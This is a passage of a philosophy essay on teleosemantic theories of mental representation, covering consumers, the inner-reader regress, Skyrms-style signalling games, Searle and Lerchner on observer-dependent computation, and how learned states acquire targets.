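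Mentioning the predator gives an informative explanation of the plover's display, because the bird would have behaved the same way if the predator had come from another direction and looked different. Describing the exact pattern of light on the bird's retina instead would miss this. The chemicals give a more informative explanation of the ant's behavior, since the ant carries away anything that has the right ones, dead or alive. Vasopressin fails the requirement because, by assumption, its producer responds to only one kind of stimulus. The fuel gauge on the standby generator also fails, because it has only one float.

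The requirement seems too strict. When honeybees smell a particular flower inside the hive, they fly to places where they have found that flower before. The state that the smell causes in a bee's brain probably has only one kind of cause, a mixture of chemicals reaching the antennae. But whether the bee flies, and where, also depends on its memory of where plants are and on past rewards, and other things can prompt the same flight. To explain why the bee flew to a particular chrysanthemum, we have to mention that it remembered where the plant was as well as what it smelled, and this looks like the kind of explanation that representations are useful for.

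Burge may be willing to say that the bee's state is not a representation, since he thinks states of smell usually aren't. But the number of cues an animal needs depends mostly on how hard something is to detect, and has little to do with how the animal then uses the information. So a state should not fail to be a representation just because one cue happens to be reliable.

### Active consumers

An alternative is to require more of the consumer. Gunpowder and kidneys seem passive, because what they do depends entirely on what acts on them. An ant that smells an alarm chemical and rushes towards its source seems more active, even though its response is stereotyped, because it can also run for many other reasons. This difference is hard to state precisely.

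One suggestion is that the consumer must be able to respond to the same vehicle in more than one way, and that each response must be part of its function. The silk tree is a problem for this suggestion. It folds its leaves at night with the help of a chemical called leaf-closing factor, which acts on potassium channels in a joint at the base of the leaf. The channels let ions through, water follows, and the cells of the joint change size. If the tree also had a chemical that could block leaf-closing factor, the joint would sometimes fold the leaf in response to it and sometimes not, but the joint would be just as passive as before.

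Another suggestion is that the consumer must be able to produce the same behaviour in response to something else. But if a second organ also detected concentrated blood and released a different hormone with the same effect on the kidneys as vasopressin, the kidneys would meet this requirement too, even though vasopressin would affect them exactly as it does now.

A third version does better. It compares the narrowest mechanism whose function is to behave differently when the vehicle occurs with the narrowest mechanism whose function is to generate the resulting behaviour. It requires that, for at least one behaviour the vehicle causes, neither mechanism is a component of the other, although they can share parts. In the ant, the mechanism that detects the alarm chemical activates the motor system, which also makes the ant run on other occasions. In the silk tree, the potassium channels are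 components of the joint that moves the leaf, so leaf-closing factor fails the test. Vasopressin probably fails it for the same reason.

When the two mechanisms are separate, there are two things to explain. We can explain how the ant runs without mentioning the alarm chemical, and then explain how its running is coordinated with the situations that require it. Mentioning content helps with the second explanation. With vasopressin there is no second thing to explain, because the release of the hormone is how the kidneys come to retain more water.

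This version is promising but still tentative. It is proposed only as a sufficient condition for a state with a producer and a consumer to be a representation, so other states, such as the plover's, might qualify because of how they are produced. It is also hard to apply inside the brain. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, can represent how rewarding different outcomes would be. Other frontal areas combine it with information about which actions lead to which outcomes, and calculate a value for each action. If the behaviour to be explained is this calculation, a single mechanism may both respond to the activity and produce the result, so the activity seems to fail the test. If the behaviour is the person's subsequent movement, the motor system is a separate mechanism, so the activity passes. The test does not determine which of these is the relevant behaviour.

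The test may also still be too liberal. The fuel gauge passes it because the switch that responds to the needle is separate from the pump that refills the tank. Ramsey's automatic tap apparently passes too, if the signal from its sensor goes to a circuit that opens a separate valve. Anyone who agrees with Ramsey that the tap does not use representations will want a stricter test.

### Using a state when its cause is absent

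Some philosophers hold that a state is a representation only if the system can use it when the thing it represents is absent. This requirement is easy to meet if it means only that the state can occur when that thing is absent. Male sticklebacks, for example, recognise rivals by their red bellies and attack them, and Artiga points out that the state behind the attack can occur when there is no red belly. A spark can also occur in a pistol when nobody has pulled the trigger, so on this reading the requirement does not exclude even the spark.

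A stronger requirement is that the system can go on using the state to deal with something after losing contact with it, as a person does when she walks to a shop that is out of sight. This excludes sparks and vasopressin, but it also excludes too much. For example, it excludes a visual state that guides someone's hand to a cup but disappears as soon as she closes her eyes, even though that state can be wrong about where the cup is and make her miss it.

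Sterelny's notion of a decoupled representation instead concerns the state's effects. Cao (2022), in *What are representations for?*, describes such representations as internal states that track aspects of the world but do not have the function of controlling particular behaviours. A person's belief that there is water in a stream is decoupled, since she can use it to find a drink, to wash or to avoid getting wet. The stickleback's state is not decoupled, because its only role is to cause an attack. Artiga asks why a state must be decoupled to be a representation. He finds that the usual answer is that we can explain other states without mentioning representation, which is Burge's argument again. Decoupled states are clearly more useful than the stickleback's, but it does not follow that the stickleback's state represents nothing.

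### Where is the consumer in a brain?

The bees that consume a dance are easy to identify, but the consumer of a pattern of brain activity is much harder to find. In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin discuss Cao's 2012 analysis of this problem. Cao considered several possible signals, including single electrical impulses, the chemicals that neurons release, and impulses across many neurons, and several possible receivers, such as the cells on either side of a synapse and whole assemblies of neurons. She concluded that only the organism as a whole is flexible and competent enough to receive rich content.

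A neuron in the visual system may respond when there is an edge in view, but the cell that receives its impulses responds only to regularities and rewards in its immediate surroundings. Cao therefore thought that the signal could at most have a content like "I'm active!" Evolution has coordinated these local events with what the whole animal needs, but the cell itself has no stake in anything outside the body. Neurons may not even be the right units to consider. *Signaling in the Brain* (2022) discusses whether synapses, or cells other than neurons, might be better candidates for the brain's senders and receivers.

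Hutto and Myin extend Cao's conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity. They argue that brain activity covaries with things in the world and influences what the organism does, but has no representational content. They have other objections to Millikan's kind of theory, but Cao's analysis alone does not establish this conclusion, because a pattern of activity in the brain could still be the vehicle even if only the whole organism can be a consumer.

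Shea draws a different lesson from Cao's work. He doubts that there is a principled way to identify consumers in the brain, if a consumer is a device whose output determines content. Behaviour usually depends on many vehicles at once, and often no single part of the brain takes them all as input and produces the behaviour as output.

One way to avoid this problem is to treat each stage of processing as the consumer of the stage before. Papineau suggests that the outputs of edge detectors in the visual system represent edges because the mechanism that constructs representations of whole objects treats them in a way appropriate to edges. But this mechanism produces more representations, not behaviour. Shea objects that it is unclear whether we can define its success without mentioning content. If it succeeds when it represents objects correctly, the explanation is circular.

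Papineau can reply that later mechanisms in turn use the representations of objects, and so on until we reach behaviour, which we can judge by its effects on the animal. This is a good reply if the brain processes information in a simple sequence. But connections in the brain run forwards, backwards and sideways, and some skip stages, so many areas have no single next stage.

### Shea's account without consumers

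Shea therefore does not rely on consumers to determine content. He starts with the "task functions" of the whole system, which are outcomes that the system brings about in its surroundings and that a process such as natural selection or learning has stabilised. One example is a rat's ability to get to food from many places in a maze. Some internal states have exploitable relations to things outside the system, meaning they correlate with those things or share their structure. These states have content when the system uses the relations to perform its task functions.

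Shea explains this kind of use by describing the steps that lead from input to output. Suppose a system has learned to move in the same direction as a surface it sees. It might detect the colour and motion of each small patch separately, work out which patches belong to the same surface, and then calculate the overall direction. This description is correct only if some of the system's internal states correlate with the colours of patches and others with their motion, and if the system combines them as the calculation requires. No particular part has to be the consumer. Another system could produce the same movements by looking up each input in a stored table, and it might have no states with these contents.

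This account also excludes cases like the flintlock pistol. Shea discusses one of Ramsey's examples, a rifle whose firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger. Saying that the pin represents the trigger pull would only repeat, link by link, the causal explanation of how the rifle fires. He says the same about bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which line them up with the earth's magnetic field and so determine which way they swim. The rat's movements, by contrast, vary from one run to the next, and a description of the causes of each run would not reveal what the successful runs have in common, which is that the rat correctly represented where it was and where the food was.

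Shea keeps part of the consumer's role. In Millikan's account, the mechanism that takes the vehicle as input is also the one whose success depends on whether the content matches the target. Shea separates these roles. Any number of processes can take the vehicle as input, but success or failure belongs to the whole system. Something must still respond to the vehicle, because a correlation that makes no difference to later processing cannot help explain how the system performs its task. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything in a brain responds to a particular pattern.

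Shea and Cao can therefore agree that it is the organism that deals with the world. But Shea still allows a pattern of neural activity to be about something other than neurons. If the pattern correlates with an edge, and the animal avoids an obstacle because its brain uses that correlation, the pattern can represent the edge even though no cell that receives it deals with edges itself.

Shea's account can make it harder to work out what a state represents. We can find the content of a dance by asking what the bees that observe it need it to correspond to. If ten brain areas use the activity in another area, each may need that activity to correspond to something different. Shea has to work out which of the activity's many correlations explain how the animal performs its task, and the answer may depend on which task we consider.

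## Whether a consumer must understand what it reads

Millikan and Shea disagree about whether a single mechanism determines what a state represents, but they agree that something in the system has to respond to the state. A person who responds to a written sentence usually does so because she understands it. If mechanisms in the brain also had to understand the states they respond to, both accounts would presuppose understanding, which is one of the things a theory of representation should explain.

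### The regress

The worry is an old one. As Slezak recounts, Joseph Glanvill asked in 1661 how the soul could tell which object a motion in the nerves stood for, as Descartes's theory of perception seemed to require. Glanvill thought that a soul that had never learned this code would be like an illiterate person looking at letters. We can state the general argument in three premises:

1. A representation needs a user.
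2. To use a representation, the user must grasp its meaning.
3. To grasp its meaning, the user must have a further representation inside it.

The further representation also needs a user, and that user needs yet another representation to grasp its meaning, and so on without end. We therefore never explain how anything grasps a meaning.

Someone could try to stop the regress by denying premise 3 and saying that the inner reader understands without any further representation. Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, uses an argument from Thomas Reid and Edmund Husserl that counts against this. Suppose Jones can think about Lincoln only by interpreting an inner symbol as standing for Lincoln. To do this, he needs an idea of Lincoln that does not come from the symbol. Otherwise he would only be judging that the symbol is about whatever it is about. But if he already has such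 an idea, he does not need the symbol to think about Lincoln.

An inner reader can be hard to spot in a scientific theory. Slezak's example is Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental imagery, on which the brain displays images in a "visual buffer" and higher parts of the visual system inspect them. Kosslyn and his colleagues denied that this involved a homunculus, because they had written a computer program that implemented the theory. Slezak replies that a program can contain an unnoticed homunculus as easily as a prose theory can. In one of their later diagrams, a box inside the buffer labelled "attention window" does the looking, and they don't explain how. A working program shows that the steps it performs need no understanding, but it doesn't show this about steps that the program leaves out or that its users supply when they look at the output.

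### Interpreters outside the system

An engineer who labels a voltage "1" gives it a meaning without being part of the circuit. Experimenters do the same when they decide what a pattern of brain activity stands for. Such an interpreter is a person outside the system, not a homunculus inside it, so there is nothing mysterious about how she understands the labels. But she can't be the source of all content, because her own thoughts have content too.

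Words plausibly get their meaning from people's thoughts. As Shea points out, "cat" is about cats because it makes people think about cats, but we cannot explain what thoughts are about in the same way. Horst describes the circle that results if we try. We explain what a person's thought means by the meaning of a symbol, and the symbol's meaning by the thoughts of whoever interprets it. Those thoughts need symbols of their own, which also need an interpreter.

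Shea therefore holds that content must depend on facts about the system that are true whether or not anyone interprets it. He also thinks patterns of error support this. In the earlier example, a system works out how a surface is moving from the colours and motions of small patches. If it misrepresents the colour of a patch, it is likely to get the overall motion wrong too. If processing runs only from the patches to the overall motion, a mistake that first arises about the overall motion will not affect what the system represents about the patches. We would have no reason to expect this pattern if the contents were only an observer's convenient summary of the system's behaviour.

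### Parts that understand nothing

Most defenders of inner representation reject premise 2, that using a representation requires grasping its meaning. Shea credits their basic strategy to the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978). The strategy is to explain a complex mental capacity by the interaction of simpler components, then explain each of those by still simpler ones, until the remaining components need no mental abilities to work. It is called homuncular functionalism because we can think of the intermediate components as homunculi, as long as each can do less than the one it helps to explain.

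Suppose a theory includes an inner clerk who can multiply 6 by 7. We can replace him with a clerk who can only add, and who adds 7 to a running total six times. We can then replace the second clerk with parts that each handle one column of binary digits. For the rightmost column, the part writes 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and carries 1 if both are. A few switches can do this. Whether a switch closes depends on the voltage across it, not on which number the voltage stands for, so the switch doesn't need another clerk inside it.

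In premise 2, the consumer acts as it does because it grasps what the vehicle means. Applying the strategy to consumers reverses this explanation. On Shea's version, the consumer's tendency to react to the vehicle in a certain way is part of what gives the vehicle its meaning. Bees that watch a dance don't need to understand it, as long as it causes them to fly to the corresponding place. Shea thinks the same strategy works for his own account, which doesn't require there to be a single consumer.

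The consumer would have reacted in the same way whatever the vehicle meant, so content doesn't explain the reaction itself, but it can still explain why the reaction succeeded. The needle's angle alone explains why the switch on the standby generator closes, but we need to mention the fuel to explain why closing it at that moment kept the generator running. Shea makes the related point that the steps of a calculation in the brain have to be appropriate to what the states represent, but the mechanism that carries them out need not be sensitive to content as such.

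The strategy has to work case by case, and nobody has carried it out for all of human thought. Shea's theory covers only states that are not conscious and are not beliefs or desires. He opens his book with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies, who thinks correlation and function might explain the content of these simpler states but probably not the content of beliefs. So for a person, understanding a sentence may require much more than having a mechanism that reacts to it appropriately.

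### A signalling game

Millions of years of selection have matched the bees' dance to the response. In a signalling game, we can watch a similar match develop from nothing. David Lewis introduced these games in *Convention* (1969) to explain how signals could acquire conventional meanings without an earlier agreement in words. His players were rational and had expectations about one another's expectations. Brian Skyrms later studied versions in which the players learn only by trial and error, and he describes many of them in *Signals* (2010).

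In the simplest version, the world is in state 1 or state 2, with equal probability. A sender detects the state and produces signal A or signal B. A receiver detects the signal, but not the state, and performs act 1 or act 2. They succeed if the act has the same number as the state.

The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball for act 1 and one for act 2. On every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn it used. After a failure, they add nothing.

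The probability of success on the first round is 0.5. Suppose that the world happens to be in state 1, the sender happens to produce A, and the receiver happens to perform act 1. The sender's urn for state 1 now has two A balls and one B ball, and the receiver's urn for A has two balls for act 1 and one for act 2. We can find the new probability of success in each state by adding up the two routes to it, through A and through B:

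State 1: (2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18

State 2: (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12

The average is 37/72, or about 0.51. The players handle state 1 better than before but state 2 worse, because A now tends to produce act 1 whatever the state is.

If the next success comes in state 2 through B, the probability of success rises to 5/9, or about 0.56, in both states. If it comes through A instead, the two successes cancel out, and the probability returns to exactly 0.5 in both. The first success has made B the more likely route, since in state 2 the players now have a 1/4 chance of succeeding through B and only a 1/6 chance through A. A lucky success with one signal in one state therefore makes the players more likely to come to use the other signal for the other state.

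In 2009, Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved that the players in this game approach perfect success with probability 1. The players end up using A for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse, and by symmetry the two outcomes are equally likely.

The result does not extend to every signalling game. With three states, three signals and three acts, the players can get stuck using one signal for both state 1 and state 2 and the other two signals for state 3. The receiver then has to guess between act 1 and act 2 when it gets the shared signal, so the players succeed only two-thirds of the time. In Jeffrey Barrett's simulations of this game, roughly one run in ten failed to reach perfect signalling. Learning can also fail with only two states if one is more likely than the other. If the world is in state 1 on 90% of rounds, a receiver that always performs act 1 succeeds 90% of the time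 without using the signals, and learning sometimes settles on that strategy.

When learning succeeds, the game has every part of a representation, even though neither player ever understands anything. The signal is the vehicle, the current state of the world is the target, and the receiver is the consumer. Suppose the players have settled on A for state 1. The receiver performs act 1 in response to A because this succeeded when the world was in state 1, so Millikan's theory implies that A represents that the world is in state 1. The sender will still occasionally draw an A ball in state 2, and that signal will be wrong.

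The game raises two problems, but neither calls for an inner reader. First, whoever sets up the game decides what counts as success, whereas in an animal, natural selection or feedback would have to determine this. Second, such a simple game gives no reason to say that A describes state 1 rather than directing the receiver to perform act 1, as with Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations.

### Searle on symbols and syntax

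John Searle (1980) imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. By following the rules, she writes answers that a Chinese speaker would accept, but she does not understand the questions. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols according to rules is not enough for understanding. He thought that putting the room inside a robot would not help, because the signals from the robot's cameras would reach her as more symbols she could not read.

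Slezak thinks Searle's Chinese room argument refutes only the view that somebody must be able to read symbols. No part of a brain has to read its input the way the person in the room would have to read Chinese, so her failure to understand the characters does not show that they lack content. This seems right about content, but it does not show that Searle was wrong about understanding.

Searle's later argument, from 1992, is a more direct threat to homuncular functionalism. He claimed that syntax is not intrinsic to physics, so whether something counts as a symbol depends on an observer. The explanation of the multiplying clerk ended with switches, but it described their voltages as 1s and 0s. If nothing in the physics makes a voltage a 1, the last homunculus is still there, outside the machine, assigning the digits. Hilary Putnam had raised a similar worry in 1988, arguing that if we can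 freely choose which physical states correspond to which machine states, every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton (an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states).

Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on observers but deny that everything about a computation does. Engineers choose which voltages count as high and which voltage to call "1", but the device then determines whether a high voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or stores a memory. Putnam's mappings match a sequence of physical states, after the fact, with a sequence of abstract ones. But a computing mechanism must also be one that would have responded correctly to inputs it did not receive, and we can test this by intervening on it. Few of the mappings that fit what a system did would also fit what it would have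 done given other inputs.

However, Searle is right that the physics of a logic gate does not by itself determine what the gate computes. Suppose a gate's output voltage is high only when both of its inputs are high. If we call high voltages 1 and low voltages 0, the gate computes "and". If we swap the labels, the same gate computes "or", because its output is now 0 only when both inputs are 0. Nothing inside the gate makes one description more correct than the other.

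But a signal can have content without an observer choosing between these descriptions. Suppose the standby generator has two tanks, each with a sensor whose voltage is high when the tank is low on fuel. The gate receives both voltages, and a high output starts the pump. However an engineer labels the voltages, the output is high when both tanks are low, and this is why starting the pump keeps the generator running. On a theory based on functions, the output can represent that both tanks are low even if there is no answer to whether the gate computes "and" or "or".

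*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Searle's position against replies that appeal to physical mechanisms. It argues that computation remains an abstract, observer-dependent description even when a physical device carries it out. This may be a good reason not to identify minds with computations, but it is a weaker reason to deny that the gate's output has content, because the explanation of that content did not depend on calling the process a computation.

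### Symbols and conventions

Horst mainly criticizes a theory, defended by Jerry Fodor, that a person who believes something stands in a certain functional relation to a symbol in her head that has the right meaning. Horst asks what "meaning" could be here. Ordinary symbols have meanings because the people who produce them intend them to, because someone interprets them that way, or because a community has a convention. Each of these involves people's thoughts, so none can explain how thoughts in general have content.

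Horst also argues against the idea that a symbol means something if we could interpret it that way. This would require only a mapping from symbols to meanings, and such mappings are too easy to find. The same inner symbol can be mapped to Lincoln, the number two or the Crimean War, so if a mapping were enough, every belief would be about everything. He adds that symbols depend on conventions even before they have meanings, because two differently shaped marks count as the same letter only through a shared practice.

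The signals in the game do not get their content in any of these ways. We could map signal A to either state, but only one state explains why the receiver's response to A became established. Sorting the signals into types doesn't require a shared practice either. Two signals are of the same type if the receiver draws from the same urn in response to both. Shea treats vehicles in the brain similarly, counting them as the same type if the system processes them in the same way.

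Horst could reply that these signals are not symbols in his sense, and that anyone who says they have "meaning" is using the word in a new sense and has to show that the new sense is useful. That demand is fair, but inner states might still represent without being symbols. In the preface to the 2011 edition, Horst explains that his argument was about symbolic representation, and he regrets not having said more about what other notions of representation might contribute to cognitive science.

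### Function and truth

Hutto and Myin deny that functions can provide content in any sense that involves truth. Mann and Pain (2021) explain this argument and reply to it in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*. Hutto and Myin accept that an external condition may reliably cause an inner state, that the state may tend to produce certain effects, and that selection may have favoured it for both reasons. But they argue that the state may only have the function of guiding the animal's responses. It need not have the function of representing that things are a certain way, and only a state that does this can be true or false. Covariation does not supply a truth condition, and adding a function does not change that. They call this the hard problem of content, and they think that content depends on social practices.

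They also require a representation to present its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that the morning star is a planet and doubt that the evening star is, although both are Venus. Philosophers call this feature intensionality. Natural selection does not seem able to produce it, because a frog that catches flies does equally well however we describe what it catches.

Mann and Pain reply that the argument assumes that all theories based on functions begin with natural covariation. Some do, including Dretske's, but Millikan's begins with a rule that the producer and consumer of a signal have evolved together to follow. A signal can fail to fit its rule, so unlike a natural sign, it can be wrong. For example, a frog's visual system signals the tongue to snap when a small dark thing moves nearby. The signal is true if the thing is a fly but false if it is only a shadow, and its falsity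 then explains why the frog gets nothing to eat.

Hutto and Myin accept that the frog's state has a function and can go wrong, so they could agree with all of this except the words "true" and "false". Mann and Pain therefore suspect that the dispute about truth is only verbal, unless content also requires intensionality. They deny that it does, because Millikan can explain examples like Venus without appealing to different ways of presenting the same object. They make a similar complaint about Burge and Michael Rescorla, who also require more than a function but do not specify what.

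John Haugeland offered a more specific objection. He imagined a species of bird that eats butterflies, some of which are poisonous. Most of the poisonous ones are yellow, and the birds have evolved a mechanism that stops them from attacking yellow prey. A rare pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the mechanism, though butterflies with this pattern are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that we cannot say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal member of the species responds this way. We can use biology to identify one bird as defective, but not to make sense of the idea that the whole species is wrong.

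Mann and Pain answer that Haugeland's own requirement, that a thinker must be committed to objects behaving consistently, might depend on functions. Millikan's theory suggests a more direct answer. Avoiding a butterfly helped the birds' ancestors when the butterfly was poisonous, so the state represents that the prey is poisonous. On this view, Haugeland is right that the birds don't mistake the stripes for yellow, but they do mistake an edible butterfly for a poisonous one, and the whole species can make this mistake.

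This is enough to explain how a state can be wrong, but not how a person can have two different beliefs about Venus. If Millikan's treatment of such cases fails, Hutto and Myin may be right that beliefs need more than functions. Even then, the frog's state could represent something without being like a belief.

### Lerchner's mapmaker

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, revives the idea of an inner reader and adds that it must be conscious. He argues that physics is continuous, while symbolic computation requires a finite set of meaningful states, so something has to divide up the continuous physics. He claims that only an active agent that already has experiences, which he calls the mapmaker, can do this. If he is right, computation depends on experience and so cannot produce it. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), Lerchner,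 who works at Google DeepMind, states that these are not his employer's views.

Ma and Kanai repeat Lerchner's example of a changing voltage that could be read as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, as the symphony backwards and upside down, or as a series of stock prices, with nothing in the voltage to make one of these readings correct. Lerchner thinks that an artificial system could be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of and never because of the program it runs.

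His conclusion is about consciousness, but his argument also challenges the view that content needs no inner reader. If a signal can't count as A rather than B until a conscious mapmaker has divided up the possibilities, then the signals in the signalling game have content only because we observe and interpret them.

The voltage example shows that a sequence of physical states does not determine its own interpretation, but physical systems can still divide continuous quantities into classes. The switch on the standby generator responds one way to every needle position below a quarter full and another way to every position above it. Nerve cells do something similar without an engineer to set the threshold. A small change in a cell's voltage usually has little effect, but one that takes it past a threshold triggers a full electrical impulse. However we describe this division, the same inputs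 make the cell fire. Representations need not be discrete anyway, since the angle of a bee's dance varies continuously with the direction of the nectar.

Lerchner might reply that these are only physical differences, and that the classes are not meaningful until someone has concepts for them. But a theory based on functions offers an explanation of how they become meaningful, and he would have to show what is wrong with it. *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, an informal reply on the forum LessWrong, quotes Alex Bogdan's related objection that Lerchner treats having a genuine concept as already requiring consciousness, which risks settling the question by definition. The post adds that Lerchner himself describes the mapmaker as an active physical process, and asks why a computer could not carry out the same process.

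### How representation begins

In the signalling game, signals that initially had no content acquired it. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that none of the main theories of representation can explain such a transition. These theories usually address what determines the content of a state that already represents, whereas Wu asks how a physical system first comes to have representations.

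Wu is interested in states with three features. They are directed at a target. The system's later operations are sensitive to what the states are about, not just to their place in a statistical pattern. And when the states are wrong, this counts as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just in an observer's judgement. Learning can produce internal patterns that capture statistical regularities, as it does in large language models, but Wu thinks this does not settle whether the patterns have these features.

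Wu examines five approaches and argues that each relies at some point on the kind of organisation it has to explain. Theories like Millikan's rely on natural selection, which does not presuppose representation. But in Wu's view, selection can give a state content only if later mechanisms already use the state to guide behaviour in the right way, and a system with such mechanisms already uses content. If we explain this use by an earlier stage of selection, the same question arises about that stage. Wu calls this the Representation Regress. Unlike the regress of inner readers, which is a series of users inside one another, it is a series of explanations.

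Wu accepts that every explanation has to start somewhere. Early geneticists could take genes for granted when they explained inheritance, because they were not trying to explain genes. But they could not have used genetic replication to explain how the first replicator appeared. Wu thinks people make a similar mistake when they use theories of representation to explain how representation began. A better theory would have to describe the earlier system without presupposing representation, and make the transition intelligible.

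The signalling game seems to meet both conditions, at least for simple signals. At the start, the receiver responds to each signal at random, and we can describe its urns, its acts and the rule for adding balls without mentioning content. The first success is a coincidence, and signal A does not represent anything yet. Later, the receiver responds to A as it does because of earlier successes in state 1, and this history gives A its function. A need not start to represent on an exact round. Similarly, in evolution, a cell might by chance respond to a chemical in a way that helps it, and its descendants might inherit the response because it helped.

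The receiver is sensitive only to which signal it gets, not to what the signal is about, and Wu could object to this. But the same is true of the switches in a calculator and, if Shea is right, of every mechanism in the brain that processes representations. If "sensitive to content" means that a mechanism must respond to the content as such, Wu's second feature comes close to premise 2 of the original regress, so theories that reject that premise will unsurprisingly be unable to accommodate the feature. If it means only that the mechanism responds in a way that suits the content, because responding that way led to success in the past, then the receiver has the feature.

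The game accounts less well for the abilities that Wu considers typical of such states, like reasoning by rules and combining ideas in new ways. Wu does not include these abilities in the definition, but they are much of what people want a theory of thought to explain. A receiver with two urns has neither ability, and nobody has shown that adding more urns would produce them.

### Content and experience

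The signalling game supports the claim that content needs no inner reader, but not the separate claim that a system that consumes content must have experiences. If learning gives signal A a content, it does so by changing the numbers of balls in some urns, and hardly anyone would conclude from this that the urns have experiences.

People also seem to use representations without being conscious of them. In Shea's example, a person walking along a street continually adjusts her steps to the path and the people around her. Her brain processes information about both, although she may be paying attention to something else. Shea leaves consciousness out of his theory partly for this reason and partly because it raises many other difficulties.

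Lerchner could be wrong about content but right about consciousness. Even if a machine's internal states represent its surroundings without needing a conscious mapmaker to interpret them, experience could still depend on the physical constitution of brains, as he and Searle believe in different ways. For the same reason, an argument that a machine is not conscious does not show that its internal states lack content.

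In their reply, Ma and Kanai argue that if consciousness depends on computation at all, it must depend on an organisation that the system has regardless of how anyone labels it, and that this organisation must be evident in how the system responds to interventions. They claim only that these conditions are necessary. A theory of consciousness might also require that the system model itself or make information available to many of its parts at once, but they say such conditions need their own arguments.

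## What gives a learned state its target

In the signalling game, whoever sets the rules decides which acts succeed, and that decision gives the signals their targets. Nobody makes such a decision for an animal learning about its surroundings, so if its learned states can be wrong, something else has to determine what they were supposed to match.

### Why error needs a separate target

The chess machine that Cummins imagined could make errors only because its target did not depend on which position its matrix fitted. To explain error, we therefore need a theory of what a system applies a representation to, as well as a theory of what the representation fits.

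Cummins used "intender" for a mechanism whose function is to represent some particular thing, although it need not consciously intend anything. For example, a chess program may have a variable called CURRENT_POSITION. The rest of the program treats whatever the variable holds as the current position, so the current position is the target even when the variable holds a matrix that represents a different position.

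The same representation can be correct in one mechanism and an error in another. After Pavlovian conditioning, a bell causes a dog to represent food. That representation is correct if the mechanism that produces it has the function of representing what the dog should expect, but an error if the mechanism's function is to represent what the dog is hearing.

Cummins also distinguished error from falsehood. People recognise letters more easily in words than alone, and the same is true of letters in pronounceable non-words. Suppose a student remembers only the fact about words, and chooses it in an exam that asks for the best description of the effect. Her answer is true, but it is an error because the target was the broader fact.

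A programmer gave the chess variable its function, and natural selection presumably gave the visual system the function of representing the layout of nearby objects. But many learned states have no programmer and are too recent for natural selection to have shaped them individually.

### A lamp and two cups

Suppose a monkey sits in front of two cups. On half the trials, a lamp comes on and an experimenter hides a raisin under the right cup. On the other trials, the lamp stays off and the raisin is under the left cup. The monkey reaches at random at first but eventually learns to reach right whenever the lamp is on. A pattern of activity in its brain, L, has always occurred when the lamp was on, and training has now connected L to reaching right.

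One day the experimenter turns on the lamp but hides the raisin on the left. The monkey reaches right and finds nothing. If L's target is the lamp's state, L was correct, and only the monkey's response was unsuitable. If the target is the raisin's location, L misrepresented it.

For Dretske, a state gets its target through learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on his theory a state represents a condition, roughly, if it came to cause a movement because it indicated that condition. Long before the experiment, L indicated when the lamp was on, but it acquired the function of indicating something only when training gave it control of the monkey's arm.

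During training, the lamp, the pattern of light on the monkey's retina and the raisin under the right cup always occurred together, so L indicated all three and could have been recruited for indicating any of them. Dretske noticed the same difficulty with the magnetic bacteria, whose magnets normally lead them down to ocean sediment without oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. This is misrepresentation if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

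In 1986, Dretske tried to explain why a learned state L represents a raisin rather than the sights, sounds and smells that signal it. He required that the animal be able to learn any number of new signs of the same thing. If a monkey could also learn that a tone goes with a raisin on the right, and then that a smell does, there would be no fixed list of signs for L to represent instead of the raisin. Barry Loewer objected that the list is complete once the animal dies. The requirement also seems to imply that innate perceptual systems cannot misrepresent anything. Dretske later dropped it as a condition on having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

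Dretske's strict definition of indication creates another problem. Suppose the raisin is under the right cup on only 80% of the trials with the lamp on, which should still teach the monkey to reach right. L then no longer indicates the raisin's location, because indication requires a probability of 1. So L could only represent the lamp or the pattern on the retina. It would be strange if a few empty cups during training changed L's target from the raisin to the lamp. A weaker notion of information would avoid this result, but Dretske never developed one.

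Millikan answers in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* that a new item can derive a function from the mechanism that produces it. A chameleon has a mechanism whose function is to match its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If it sits on something whose colour no chameleon has encountered before, its new skin colour still has the function of matching that thing. Similarly, natural selection favoured the ability to learn from rewards because it gave the monkey's ancestors habits that fed them. The habit of reaching right derives its function from this ability, and it feeds the monkey only if there is food on the right. L therefore represents that there is food on the right, even if the cup was empty on some training trials.

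This is a better answer than Dretske's, but it depends on how we describe what learning evolved to do. Suppose the experimenter had used drops of a calorie-free sweetener instead of raisins. If the function of learning is to establish habits that nourish the animal, none of the monkey's reaches would succeed, even if it found the drop every time. But nearly all of them would succeed if the function is to establish habits that lead to sweet tastes. Both descriptions fit the monkey's ancestors, because the sweet things they ate were usually nourishing. Millikan could reply that the habit has a series of functions, including getting the drop and, later, nourishment. But then which function matters for L depends mostly on the feedback the monkey actually received, and only a little on evolution.

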